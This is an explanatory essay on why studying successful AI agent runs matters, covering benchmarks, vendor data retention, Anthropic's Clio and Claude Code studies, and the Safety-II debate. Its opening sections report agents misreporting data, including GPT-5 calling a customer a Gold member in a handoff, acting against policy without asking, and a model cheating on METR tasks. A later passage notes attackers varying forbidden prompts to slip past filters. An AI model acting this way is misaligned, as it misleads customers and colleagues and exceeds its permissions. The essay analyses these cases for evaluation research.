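A successful run that breaks any of these counts as a "corrupt success". In one case, a customer complaining about a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which showed a regular membership, but passed her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the benchmark required, so the run got full marks. The colleague might well have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

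The rejected shares below follow from the success rates before and after Cao and colleagues applied the six requirements:

| Model | Setting | Original success rate | Success rate with all six requirements | Share of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
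| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral's model scores higher than Kimi's on the original measure but lower on the stricter one. Consistency is also lower on the stricter measure. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58% of the shop tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

In the airline cases that the researchers read by hand, the most common violation also differed by model. For GPT-5 it was acting against policy, for Kimi's model it was misstating the policy, and for Mistral's it was misreporting data, such as quoting a total of $282 when the system's figures implied $542.

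These shares depend heavily on the rule that a single violation disqualifies a run. A wrong statement about baggage allowance counts the same as an unauthorised payment, and the researchers acknowledge that grading violations by severity would be a natural next step.

Some violations also look like the adjustments that Safety-II recommends studying. In one airline run, a customer asked Kimi's model to put a refund on a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, so the agent put the refund on the gift card that had paid for the original booking. This matched the benchmark's expected result, and a human clerk might have done the same. But the agent made the switch without asking the customer, although the policy required it to ask first. It had also told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. Someone studying everyday work would want to know about both, but would treat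 the wrong time as an error and the switch as a way around an obstacle, which could be a reason to change either the agent or the rule.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 judged whether each run, including its own, met the six requirements, and its own runs scored best. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that it flagged and confirmed a violation in 124 (about 95%). This is good evidence that most of the flagged runs did contain a violation. But the researchers don't report a similar check of the successes that GPT-5 accepted, so it's unclear how many violations it missed or whether it judged its own runs more leniently.

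The benchmark's scoring also had errors. In one case, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules didn't allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered her a new booking for $186. The program playing the customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book. The agent got full marks because the database was unchanged, and would have got none if it had made this legitimate booking. Cao and colleagues describe the service as arguably the best in their collection, although the agent had also tried to transfer the customer after she refused a transfer.

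In one run, the judge marked the agent down for not making a booking, although the simulation had ended before the agent could make it. At least four of the Mistral runs have a similar problem. Such cases were few, but they complicate the idea of a corrupt success, because a recorded violation can be a fault of the test, just as a recorded success can.

### Bad habits in successful runs

Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, looked for supposed bad habits in 1,815 successful and 685 failed runs by five combinations of coding program and model. The runs covered all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

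One of the habits they counted was the "search loop", in which an agent searches or reads files at least ten times in a row without editing or testing. It appeared in 56.1% of failures, so reviewers who read only failures might decide to prevent it. But it also appeared in 41.1% of successes:

| | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a search loop | about 746 | about 384 | 66% |
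| Runs without one | about 1,069 | about 301 | 78% |

Two thirds of the runs with a search loop succeeded. Their lower success rate may also reflect harder tasks, since the loops appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones. An agent that reads longer before changing an unfamiliar program may be doing the right thing. Shu and colleagues treat the loops as a clue about where to look and don't claim that the loops cause failure.

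Ending without a recognised test of the final code, another supposed bad habit, was slightly more common in successful runs (about 63.2%) than in failed ones (58.2%). This doesn't show that testing is useless, because the relationship was reversed on a second, harder benchmark. The software may also miss many tests, since it found a passing one in fewer than 5% of runs for every combination. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that untested work is bad without reading it.

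An agent can evidently do good work and still go back over earlier steps. In AgentLens's data, agents looped back to earlier work in 47.6% of Ideal runs but only 18.0% of Lucky ones, and they took redundant steps in 57.2% of Ideal runs and 24.6% of Lucky ones. Sahoo and colleagues explain that Ideal runs tend to be longer and more thorough, so they have more opportunities to repeat a step.

Blind retries are more informative. They were about equally common in Ideal runs (44.5%) and Lucky ones (39.3%), but among the runs that had them, Ideal runs wasted 2.7 steps on average and Lucky runs wasted 11.4. This suggests that agents doing good work also got stuck, but changed their approach sooner. This difference, which comes from comparing successes with each other, is more useful for improving an agent than the total number of retries.

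Successful runs also differ in how they recover. Shu and colleagues rated runs by comparing each with a successful run on the same task, then repeated the comparison using the most efficient successful run. Their rating of which files the agent worked on changed in under 1% of cases, but their rating of how it rewrote code and handled failed actions changed in 22.1%, partly because of these differences in recovery. A study of recovery would therefore need several successful runs per task.

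### What depends on the success label

What counts as success can change the main result. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes 50% of the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. A pass mark doesn't show whether the model cheated, so somebody has to examine the process before deciding how to score the run.

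The same limitation affects any system that filters runs by outcome. A sampler that keeps every failure and 5% of successes would have discarded about 116 Lucky runs and 218 Ideal ones from the 1,136 AgentLens runs. The team would lose most of its untested fixes and most of its best examples, so even a team that cares only about faults has reason to read successful runs.

Training data is often filtered the opposite way, for success. Sahoo and colleagues report that several collections of coding runs used to train models select runs by whether they passed, so a brute-force run counts as much as an orderly one. Selecting runs by a process score might produce better models, but the researchers haven't tested this, and it could also remove valid approaches that the score underrates.

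Most of this research examines successes to find hidden faults. *AGENTLENS* sorts its 122 Lucky runs into five categories and includes case studies of them, but it only briefly describes the roughly 600 runs that were efficient and atypical. Procedure-Aware Evaluation has detailed categories for violations but none for unusually good service, so the paper treats the $186 booking offer as a problem with the benchmark.

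Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether AI reviewers find more problems in a coding agent's work if they can read the record of how it was done. The reviewers all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also written the list of problems to find by comparing the agents' code with reference solutions. They found 25.9% of the listed problems with the full record and 23.0% without it, though the record helped in only four of six set-ups. Reviewers who saw a shorter version, built around the agent's messages, found 29.0%. The shorter record was more useful for this task, but the details that help reviewers find defects may not be those that explain good work.

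*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It describes a method that uses earlier successes and failures to choose a small set of test tasks, selecting those whose runs were most typical of each outcome. With 10% of the tasks, the method typically estimates an agent's overall success rate to within 5 percentage points. It makes practical use of ordinary successful runs, but it reduces each run to a position in a mathematical space, and nobody has to learn how the agent did the work.

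Sahoo and colleagues have published their runs and scores. A researcher could start with the 600 atypical successes and ask when the unusual route was better than the common one.

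## What AI companies retain and study from ordinary use

Those 600 runs come from a benchmark, and the companies that supply AI models handle far more ordinary work than any benchmark contains. If the shop's refund agent ran on Claude, the text of the kettle run would pass through Anthropic's servers, regardless of what the shop's own tracing tool kept.

### How long Anthropic keeps a conversation

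Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumer accounts, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* covers businesses, including those whose software uses Claude through the API (application programming interface).

| Situation | How long Anthropic keeps the prompts and replies |
|---|---|
| Saved chat, consumer or business | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
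| Consumer chat, if the user allows training | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Request through the API | Up to 30 days |
| API request under a zero data retention agreement | Not at all, with some exceptions |
| Chat or session flagged for breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years; the classifier's scores up to 7 years |
| Chat that the user gave feedback on | 5 years |

The API's 30-day limit also has exceptions, such as files a customer chooses to store and data the law requires Anthropic to keep.

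For a business using the API, a flag can extend retention from 30 days to two years. Anthropic's classifiers flag suspected misuse, such as coordinated spam, rather than the errors that a tail sampler looks for. They don't distinguish good work from bad, so if the agent refunded the wrong order, they would not flag the run, and Anthropic would delete it as quickly as the kettle run.

Under two other rules, Anthropic can keep good work longer than flagged text. It can keep a conversation for five years if the user gives feedback, which includes a thumbs-up, though people rate only some of their conversations. It can also keep new chats for up to five years if a consumer allows training. These copies are in training pipelines, where a model may learn from a good conversation without anyone finding out what made it good.

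### The 30-day rule for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' data retention for its Mythos-class models, its most capable, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this changed nothing for consumers, whose chats the company already kept. The new rule affected organisations with zero data retention agreements.

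The reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A system that checks each request without storing it can't detect the pattern.

The rule came with limits on how Anthropic could use the data. In lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, a commenter quoted the company's promise not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for any purpose other than safety. Anthropic named two uses, defending against new attacks and reducing false positives. It also says that no employee can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

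These limits matter more to anyone studying successful work than how long the data is kept. Hollnagel and colleagues would call the study of ordinary refunds safety work, but Anthropic's examples of safety work all concern attacks and misuse. Reducing false positives involves ordinary conversations, but a reviewer only has to decide whether each one was harmless.

Anthropic soon softened the rule. In September it announced a system that will let customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's automated systems check them for misuse (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use some of the models with zero retention. The 30-day minimum remains the default, and by November it applied to the six models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

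OpenAI's rules are similar. The company keeps logs for detecting abuse of its API for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. It may withdraw that exclusion from particular customers to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under one such arrangement, called Safety Retention, it keeps only content that its classifiers flag. Under another, it may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review. If OpenAI chose that sample at random, it would provide a baseline for ordinary work, but the company excludes the sample from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

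OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system much like Anthropic's, in which the company learns only the category and severity of an alert. In both designs, a successful refund triggers no alert, and the full record stays in storage the customer controls, where the shop could study it but the company that built the model could not.

### The case for deleting ordinary work quickly

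The kettle customer gave her e-mail address to a shop and may not know that Anthropic handled it. She also gains little from studying how well the agent served her. The shop can agree to such a study, but much of the information in its requests is about other people.

Deletion also protects her in a way that a purpose limit can't, because a deleted record can't be stolen or put to a new use after a policy change. A promise to use data only for safety depends on the company's future conduct and security, and outsiders can't easily check either. Policies can also change within months. Customers who had zero retention in May 2026 could not have it with the newest models in June, and some could again in September.

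Agents make the problem worse because they read so much. Commenters in lebovic's thread pointed out that a coding agent may send most of a company's source code to the model provider, perhaps including passwords and keys.

Some organisations also have legal duties that they can't meet just by trusting a provider's good intentions. Anthropic heard from customers whose rules restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft had restricted internal use of the models, and that regulated firms such as banks and health-care providers had been unable to adopt them.

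Studying successful work is harder to justify than looking for misuse. Anthropic could cite attempted fraud and cyberattacks when it asked customers to accept 30-day retention. Nobody suspects the kettle customer or the shop of wrongdoing, and the benefit of reading their records is uncertain.

These are good reasons for a model provider not to keep the text of ordinary runs for long. They apply less to the shop, which already holds the customer's order and payment details and has to answer her complaints. They also don't prevent a company from taking counts before it deletes the text. The shop could keep its monthly count of e-mail searches, though it could no longer answer new questions about past months.

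### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic has tried to learn from ordinary use without letting analysts read it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that has Claude read the conversations and shows analysts only summaries of large groups:

1. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation in a sample, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
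2. Clio converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the summaries, and Clio removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.

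A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the shop could summarise a month's 200,000 refunds for about $98 if they were similar in length.

Clio's summaries are fairly accurate about subject matter. On 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true categories with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. But Tamkin and colleagues can't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from such summaries.

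Suppose Anthropic used Clio to study what refund agents do when an order lookup finds nothing. One group might be "searches by the customer's e-mail address", with a count showing how common the practice was across many shops. Clio wouldn't reveal a practice that only one shop's agent used, however good it was, because it discards groups with too few accounts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is unsuitable for finding rare behaviour and can't observe what happens after a conversation ends.

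Analysts using the research version also can't trace a group back to the conversations in it. Anthropic uses a different version for safety work, which has no minimum group sizes and produces results that can be traced to individual accounts. When its results showed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, staff investigated and removed the accounts. Staff can therefore examine the cases behind a suspicious pattern, but not those behind an impressive one found in the research version.

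Even the summaries lean towards problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the instructions for the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. As a result, the tool may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". If a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. A question about what went well would probably lead Claude to find a success in every conversation, so both questions need to allow an answer such as "nothing notable".

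### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used this tool to study agents at work. It drew on 998,481 tool calls chosen at random from the API and on sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The API calls cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably join them into whole runs, whereas it can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish.

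The researchers timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January that threshold had passed 45 minutes. The threshold then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined.

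A long turn may mean that the agent made steady progress or that it got stuck, and the duration alone can't distinguish them. The measures of supervision are more informative:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude may act without approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

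By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but many experienced users let it work and step in when they see a need. This difference resembles the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. A record of failures alone could not have shown how common this practice was. The finding also led Anthropic to advise against rules that would require people to approve every action.

But the study doesn't compare the results of the two styles, so it can't show that watching is as safe as approving. It also doesn't establish that people change with experience. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

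Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. A system that treated every interruption as a failure would misclassify that last group.

The API data show less about success. If the refund agent's payment call were in the sample, Claude could see the instructions and messages that came before it, but analysts couldn't follow the run to the reply. Claude also can't tell whether some actions are real, so Anthropic doesn't know whether the financial trades in its data took place or were simulated.

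### Which coding sessions succeed

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined success directly in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and judged whether the person had done what they set out to do. A session counted as a "verified success" if Claude judged it successful and found at least one concrete sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation.

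Claude separately looked for signs of trouble, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. It also rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert.

| Result | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
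| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed with no code written, after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

The rows about sessions that ran into trouble are the most useful for studying recovery, because they separate the sessions that recovered from those that didn't. Knowledge of the task seemed to matter more than a background in programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

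These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the broad type of occupation, so the differences aren't only due to experts choosing different tasks. The ratings could still be circular, because Claude rates both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise is whether the user corrects Claude more often than Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes badly could make the user look like a novice.

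The success measure also favors work that leaves evidence of success. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, perhaps because they are more likely to say when they got what they asked for. The kettle run would probably fail this test, since the customer never confirmed that she was satisfied. Anthropic also doesn't know whether anyone used the code afterwards.

The study suggests that people who understand a task are better at rescuing it, which partly explains success, but it doesn't identify the instruction that rescued any particular session. Finding that instruction would require reading a number of rescued sessions. Anthropic used a public dataset, SWE-chat, for its published examples of success and failure.

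### Who can check the findings

In both studies Anthropic examined its own product, and Claude did much of the judging. Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of the conclusions, such as the claim that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One piece of evidence for that claim is that Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude also judged whether those tasks succeeded, and better models could explain both changes.

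The newsletter Latent Space observed that nobody else has data on Claude Code as complete as Anthropic's. Anthropic has begun to give outsiders limited access. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic chose the groups and reviewed their work for accuracy and privacy, but the groups could publish unwelcome findings.

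The Stanford group's results come closest to a study of everyday work. People often ran into friction with Claude, such as a misunderstood request, but this often helped by making them clarify what they wanted. A monitoring system would probably have recorded many of those moments as problems.

The outside researchers received only summaries and counts, so they couldn't check Claude's interpretation of any conversation. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results for Claude's users. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

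## Whether studying success teaches more than studying failure

Keeping or summarising ordinary AI work is worth the trouble only if people can learn from it. Supporters of Safety-II think organisations neglect their successes. Critics reply that people learn mostly from mistakes. The dispute mixes three claims that need different evidence:

- One failure usually contains more information than one success.
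- Investigators need successes to compare failures with.
- People can learn things from successes that no failure would show them.

All three could be true. The refund team might learn more from one wrong refund than from any single correct one, but still need hundreds of correct refunds to work out what caused the error. It might also find a good practice among those correct refunds that it would otherwise have missed.

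### How much one failure reveals

When failures are rare, the outcome of a failed run is far more informative than the outcome of a successful one. Information theory measures how surprising an event is as −log₂ of its probability. If the refund agent fails in 1% of runs, a failure has a value of 6.6 bits (−log₂ 0.01) and a success has a value of 0.014 bits (−log₂ 0.99), about 460 times less. This measure covers only the outcome, and two successful runs may have taken quite different routes to it.

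*Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) provides field evidence from organisations that launched vehicles into orbit between 1957 and 2004. Madsen and Desai concluded that these organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. In a university press release, *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai recommended analysing small failures and near misses, but did not advise seeking out failure.

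Studies of this type estimate how the chance of failure depends on past results:

chance of failure = a + b × (earlier successes) + c × (earlier failures)

A negative c suggests that each failure made later ones less likely. However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates that this method can find learning in random data. Suppose luck alone decides the results of seven launches:

| Launch | Result | Earlier successes | Earlier failures |
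|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Success | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Success | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Failure | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Success | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | Success | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | Failure | 5 | 1 |

Launches 4 and 5 both follow three successes, but launch 4 fails and launch 5 succeeds. Only launch 5 also follows a failure, so the failure seems to have helped. Successes seem to do harm because, among launches with the same number of earlier failures, the one that fails always follows the most successes. Fitting the formula to these seven launches gives b = 0.36 and c = −0.81. This looks like an organisation that learns from failure and grows careless after success, though nobody has learned anything.

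The researchers simulated 1,000 events with a constant 1% chance of failure. In one simulation, each earlier failure appeared to reduce that chance by 3.1 percentage points, a statistically significant result. They then applied the method to American liver transplants, where the apparent learning from failure was only about half as large as in random data with the same death rate.

The researchers also ran a more reliable test, using about 111,000 transplants, of whether a centre did better immediately after a patient had died within a day of surgery. The next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of about 1%. A temporary problem at the hospital, such as a staff shortage, might have caused this, and the test would not detect slow learning. The researchers don't claim that organisations never learn from failure, and they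 note that other controls in earlier studies may have reduced the bias. Still, the launch study is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests.

An organisation may also not use the information a failure contains. In interviews the paper cites, executives estimated that 2% to 5% of failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy, but that people treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. As a result, many failures go unreported.

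### Surgeons' own results and their colleagues'

In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) found a different pattern among individuals. They followed 71 heart surgeons who used a new, minimally invasive technique in more than 6,500 operations over ten years, and counted an operation as a failure if the patient died.

Surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes. KC and colleagues explain this by people's tendency to attribute their own failures to circumstances and other people's failures to mistakes. A surgeon who blames a death on the patient's condition has no reason to change her technique, but she may look for an error when a colleague's patient dies.

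Surgeons also learned more from their own failures if they had more past successes or if their colleagues had more failures.

The statistical problem in the launch study would make failures look more instructive than successes, so it can't easily explain the finding about surgeons' own results. But the surgeon study counts successful operations without recording whether anyone reviewed them. A surgeon who has completed 200 successful operations has practised 200 times, and practice alone could explain much of her improvement. Safety-II recommends examining successful work, which is different from repeating it.

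Concerns about data in some of Gino's other papers led to Many Co-Authors, a project that asked all 143 of her co-authors where the data in their joint articles came from. The project covers every joint article, so including this one isn't evidence of a problem with it.

### Soldiers who reviewed what went well

Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, directly tested the effect of reviewing successes in an experiment with 98 male soldiers from two companies of an elite Israeli unit. During a navigation course, each soldier memorised a route, then walked it alone without a map, trying to reach about five points as quickly as possible. Afterwards he discussed the exercise with a commander for about 15 minutes.

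In the second week, one company kept the unit's usual reviews, which covered only problems and failures. In the other, commanders also asked about the decisions that had led to success. The scores below are from the last three exercises of that week and depend mainly on speed and the number of points reached:

| Exercise | Failures and successes reviewed | Only failures reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 46.4 | 54.4 |
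| Second | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Third | 76.4 | 71.3 |
| Improvement | 30.0 | 16.9 |

The reviews took about the same time in both companies, 14.6 and 13.9 minutes on average. The soldiers who discussed successes therefore probably spent less time on failures, yet they improved more. If the result holds, some of the time the unit normally spent on failures was better spent on successes.

The result is fragile, though. Ellis and Davidi treat the difference in improvement as significant, but their test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also assigned whole companies to each type of review, so any other difference between the two companies could have produced the result. The company that improved more had started lower, so it had more room to improve. The companies also did the exercises a week apart, and soldiers mentioned fog and moonlight among the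 causes of their results.

The army refused to allow a group that reviewed only successes, or one that had no reviews. The experiment therefore tests whether adding successes to a review of failures helps, which is close to what Hollnagel and colleagues recommend. It can't show whether successes or failures teach more.

Ellis and Davidi also interviewed ten soldiers from each company at three points in the course. Each soldier described one success and one failure and listed the causes. The table shows the average number of causes:

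| Time of interview | Company that reviewed both: failure / success | Company that reviewed only failures: failure / success |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews changed | 7.1 / 4.2 | 6.8 / 3.8 |
| After a week of different reviews | 9.2 / 7.3 | 6.7 / 4.0 |
| After both companies had reviewed successes | 7.4 / 9.1 | 6.9 / 7.1 |

At first, soldiers in both companies explained failures much more fully than successes. The gap narrowed, and eventually reversed, only after commanders began asking about successes. So people may learn less from successes partly because nobody asks them to look. But a longer list of causes isn't necessarily more accurate, and soldiers who had practised explaining success would give longer answers.

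Ellis and Davidi accept that successes are harder to analyse. A failure shows that part of a plan or belief was wrong, whereas a success usually just makes people more confident in what they already believed. They think a review of successes is most useful when people don't know whether they succeeded through skill or luck, or when errors have consequences too serious to risk for the sake of learning. A review may reveal that a soldier found a point by accident, in which case he should change his method even though it worked.

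### Leveson's case against learning from success

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects most of Safety-II. In *Safety-III*, a paper on health care and other complex systems, she argues that Hollnagel contrasts Safety-II with a purely reactive approach that hardly anyone uses. She writes that this approach has never been standard in any industry. Hospitals sterilise instruments before anyone gets infected, and engineers look for ways a design could cause harm before they build it.

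She also finds the idea of things "going right" too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily production quota while it releases toxic chemicals, so more things going right doesn't always mean less harm. Engineers avoid this problem by naming specific hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to a loss. They try first to eliminate each hazard, then to make it rarer, and finally to limit the damage. For example, a hospital can train nurses not to connect a feeding tube to the wrong line, but it is safer to buy feeding tubes with connectors that don't fit other lines.

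Leveson objects to studying successes mainly because they breed overconfidence. When staff skip a step to save time and nothing bad happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe. They may have crossed a safety limit without knowing it, and often they find out only when someone gets hurt. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. A design flaw and a gradual change in how operators used the machine caused the overdose.

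This is a convincing argument against treating a run of successes as proof of safety, but a weaker one against examining how those successes came about. An observer who watched ordinary Therac-25 treatments might have noticed that operators were changing how they worked, even if the observer couldn't have known the change was dangerous. Leveson herself recommends monitoring systems in use to check that the designers' assumptions still hold, which requires information about ordinary operation.

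Another of her examples shows what such observation would miss. A nurse didn't give a patient a drug before surgery. She had also left it out in similar cases, without harm. This operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told her that. Someone studying ordinary handovers could have learned that doctors and nurses never discussed the drug, but the hospital would have had to analyse the new operation for hazards to see that this mattered.

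Leveson also denies that accident investigators need to study normal work. She argues that they already know why brakes usually stop a car, because engineers designed them to, so only the failures need explaining. Her argument holds for brakes but not for a practice that nobody designed, such as the refund agent's e-mail searches. Reviewers of the agent's mistakes couldn't tell whether these searches were risky without knowing how often successful runs used them.

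Leveson accepts that people can learn something when things go right, but considers this a weak way to learn compared with studying failures or running careful experiments. She credits systems engineering with the large fall in aviation accidents. Many other things about aviation changed over the same period, though, so the fall isn't a controlled test of her approach either.

### What the defenders reply

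Hollnagel and colleagues answered part of this criticism in advance by presenting Safety-II as a complement to existing methods. Dominic Cooper, another critic, quotes Hollnagel and a co-author calling it "a new perspective" rather than a new discipline or practice. This makes the claim more modest but harder to test, because a hospital can't easily measure the effect of adopting a perspective.

Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022) offer a more practical defence in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*. They take seriously the objection that "Safety-I" lumps together very different schools of thought, and they propose choosing methods to suit the work. Checklists and strict instructions work well in a specialised clinic that repeats the same procedure. In an emergency department, where demand and staffing keep changing, extra rules can add complexity and make care less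 safe.

One example from Verhagen and colleagues, which they describe as an anecdote, supports the claim that successes contain lessons of their own. An experienced secretary kept a personal checklist for patients who took blood thinners and were due for surgery, although this wasn't formally her job. When a treatment plan looked unusual, she phoned the doctors to ask whether they had intended it. An investigator who read only incident reports would probably never hear of her, because her calls prevented the incidents. A hospital that didn't know about the checklist might lose it when she retired.

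They acknowledge the difficulties. Hospitals already struggle to investigate all their adverse events, and there is almost unlimited everyday work to study. Researchers have used Hollnagel's modelling technique, FRAM, to describe work in many settings, but often can't show that the work then improved. FRAM also gives little guidance on what to change once the description is finished. Hollnagel's book on the method suggests "dampening" variation that is getting out of control, but the established ways to do that are the rules and barriers Safety-II was supposed to move beyond.

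It is also hard to measure whether Safety-II works. Verhagen and colleagues find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, and suggest assessing abilities such as learning and responding, as teachers assess students' competence. But if a hospital scored better on these abilities while harming as many patients as before, few people would call it safer. Counts of harm seem a fair test of any safety method, even if they are not the only one.

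Some successful projects have been reinterpreted in Safety-II terms. A Michigan project to reduce bloodstream infections, for instance, used a checklist and gave nurses more authority, and teams had to adapt the checklist to local conditions. The adaptation may have been essential, but a study that didn't compare teams with and without it can't show this.

Cooper (2020) goes much further in *The Emperor has no clothes*, a self-described position paper. He concludes that no published, peer-reviewed evidence establishes whether any proposition of Safety-II or related approaches is valid. This is slightly too strong, since the soldiers' experiment tested one relevant practice fifteen years earlier, though it measured navigation rather than injuries. Verhagen and colleagues are far more sympathetic to Safety-II, but they also find few studies that put it into practice effectively.

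For now, the claim that investigators need successes for comparison has the strongest support, because it follows from how rates are calculated and doesn't depend on psychology. There are good theoretical reasons to think a single failure teaches more than a single success, but field studies give mixed results. Successes plausibly contain lessons of their own, and the soldiers' experiment gives this some support, but nobody has yet shown that acting on those lessons prevents much harm.

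### From people to AI agents

The need for comparison is the point that carries over most easily to AI agents, since the arithmetic is the same for nurses and software. It may matter more for agents. Leveson can say that investigators know why brakes work because engineers designed each part. But the refund agent's decision to search by e-mail address was not designed in that much detail, so the shop has to learn from its records how successful refunds normally happen.

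Results about learning from experience apply less well to AI agents. A surgeon remembers earlier operations, but the refund agent typically starts each run with no memory of the last. Ten thousand successful refunds don't make it more skilled unless someone uses them to change its instructions, tools or training. In that case the team or a training process does the learning, and the surgeons' improvement through practice is a poor guide to how either learns.

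Engineers who read an agent's records may lose interest when a run succeeds, as the soldiers did before their commanders asked about successes. When a run fails, an engineer might look for the agent's mistake, as surgeons do with their colleagues' failures, or she might blame an unusual customer because she wrote the agent's instructions herself. The studies tested none of these possibilities. A program that reads the records can answer the same questions about every run, whatever the outcome, so a team could correct for lost interest with less effort than the army did.

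Leveson's preference for removing hazards also applies to agents. The shop could change the payment tool so that it refuses any order the agent found by e-mail until the customer confirms it. This would prevent most refunds to the wrong order, however the agent behaved. But the agent used the e-mail search in about 20,000 successful refunds in March and 80,000 in April, and each of those customers would have had to send another message. The shop needs records of successful runs to estimate the number of extra messages, so it can't fully separate removing the hazard from studying ordinary work.

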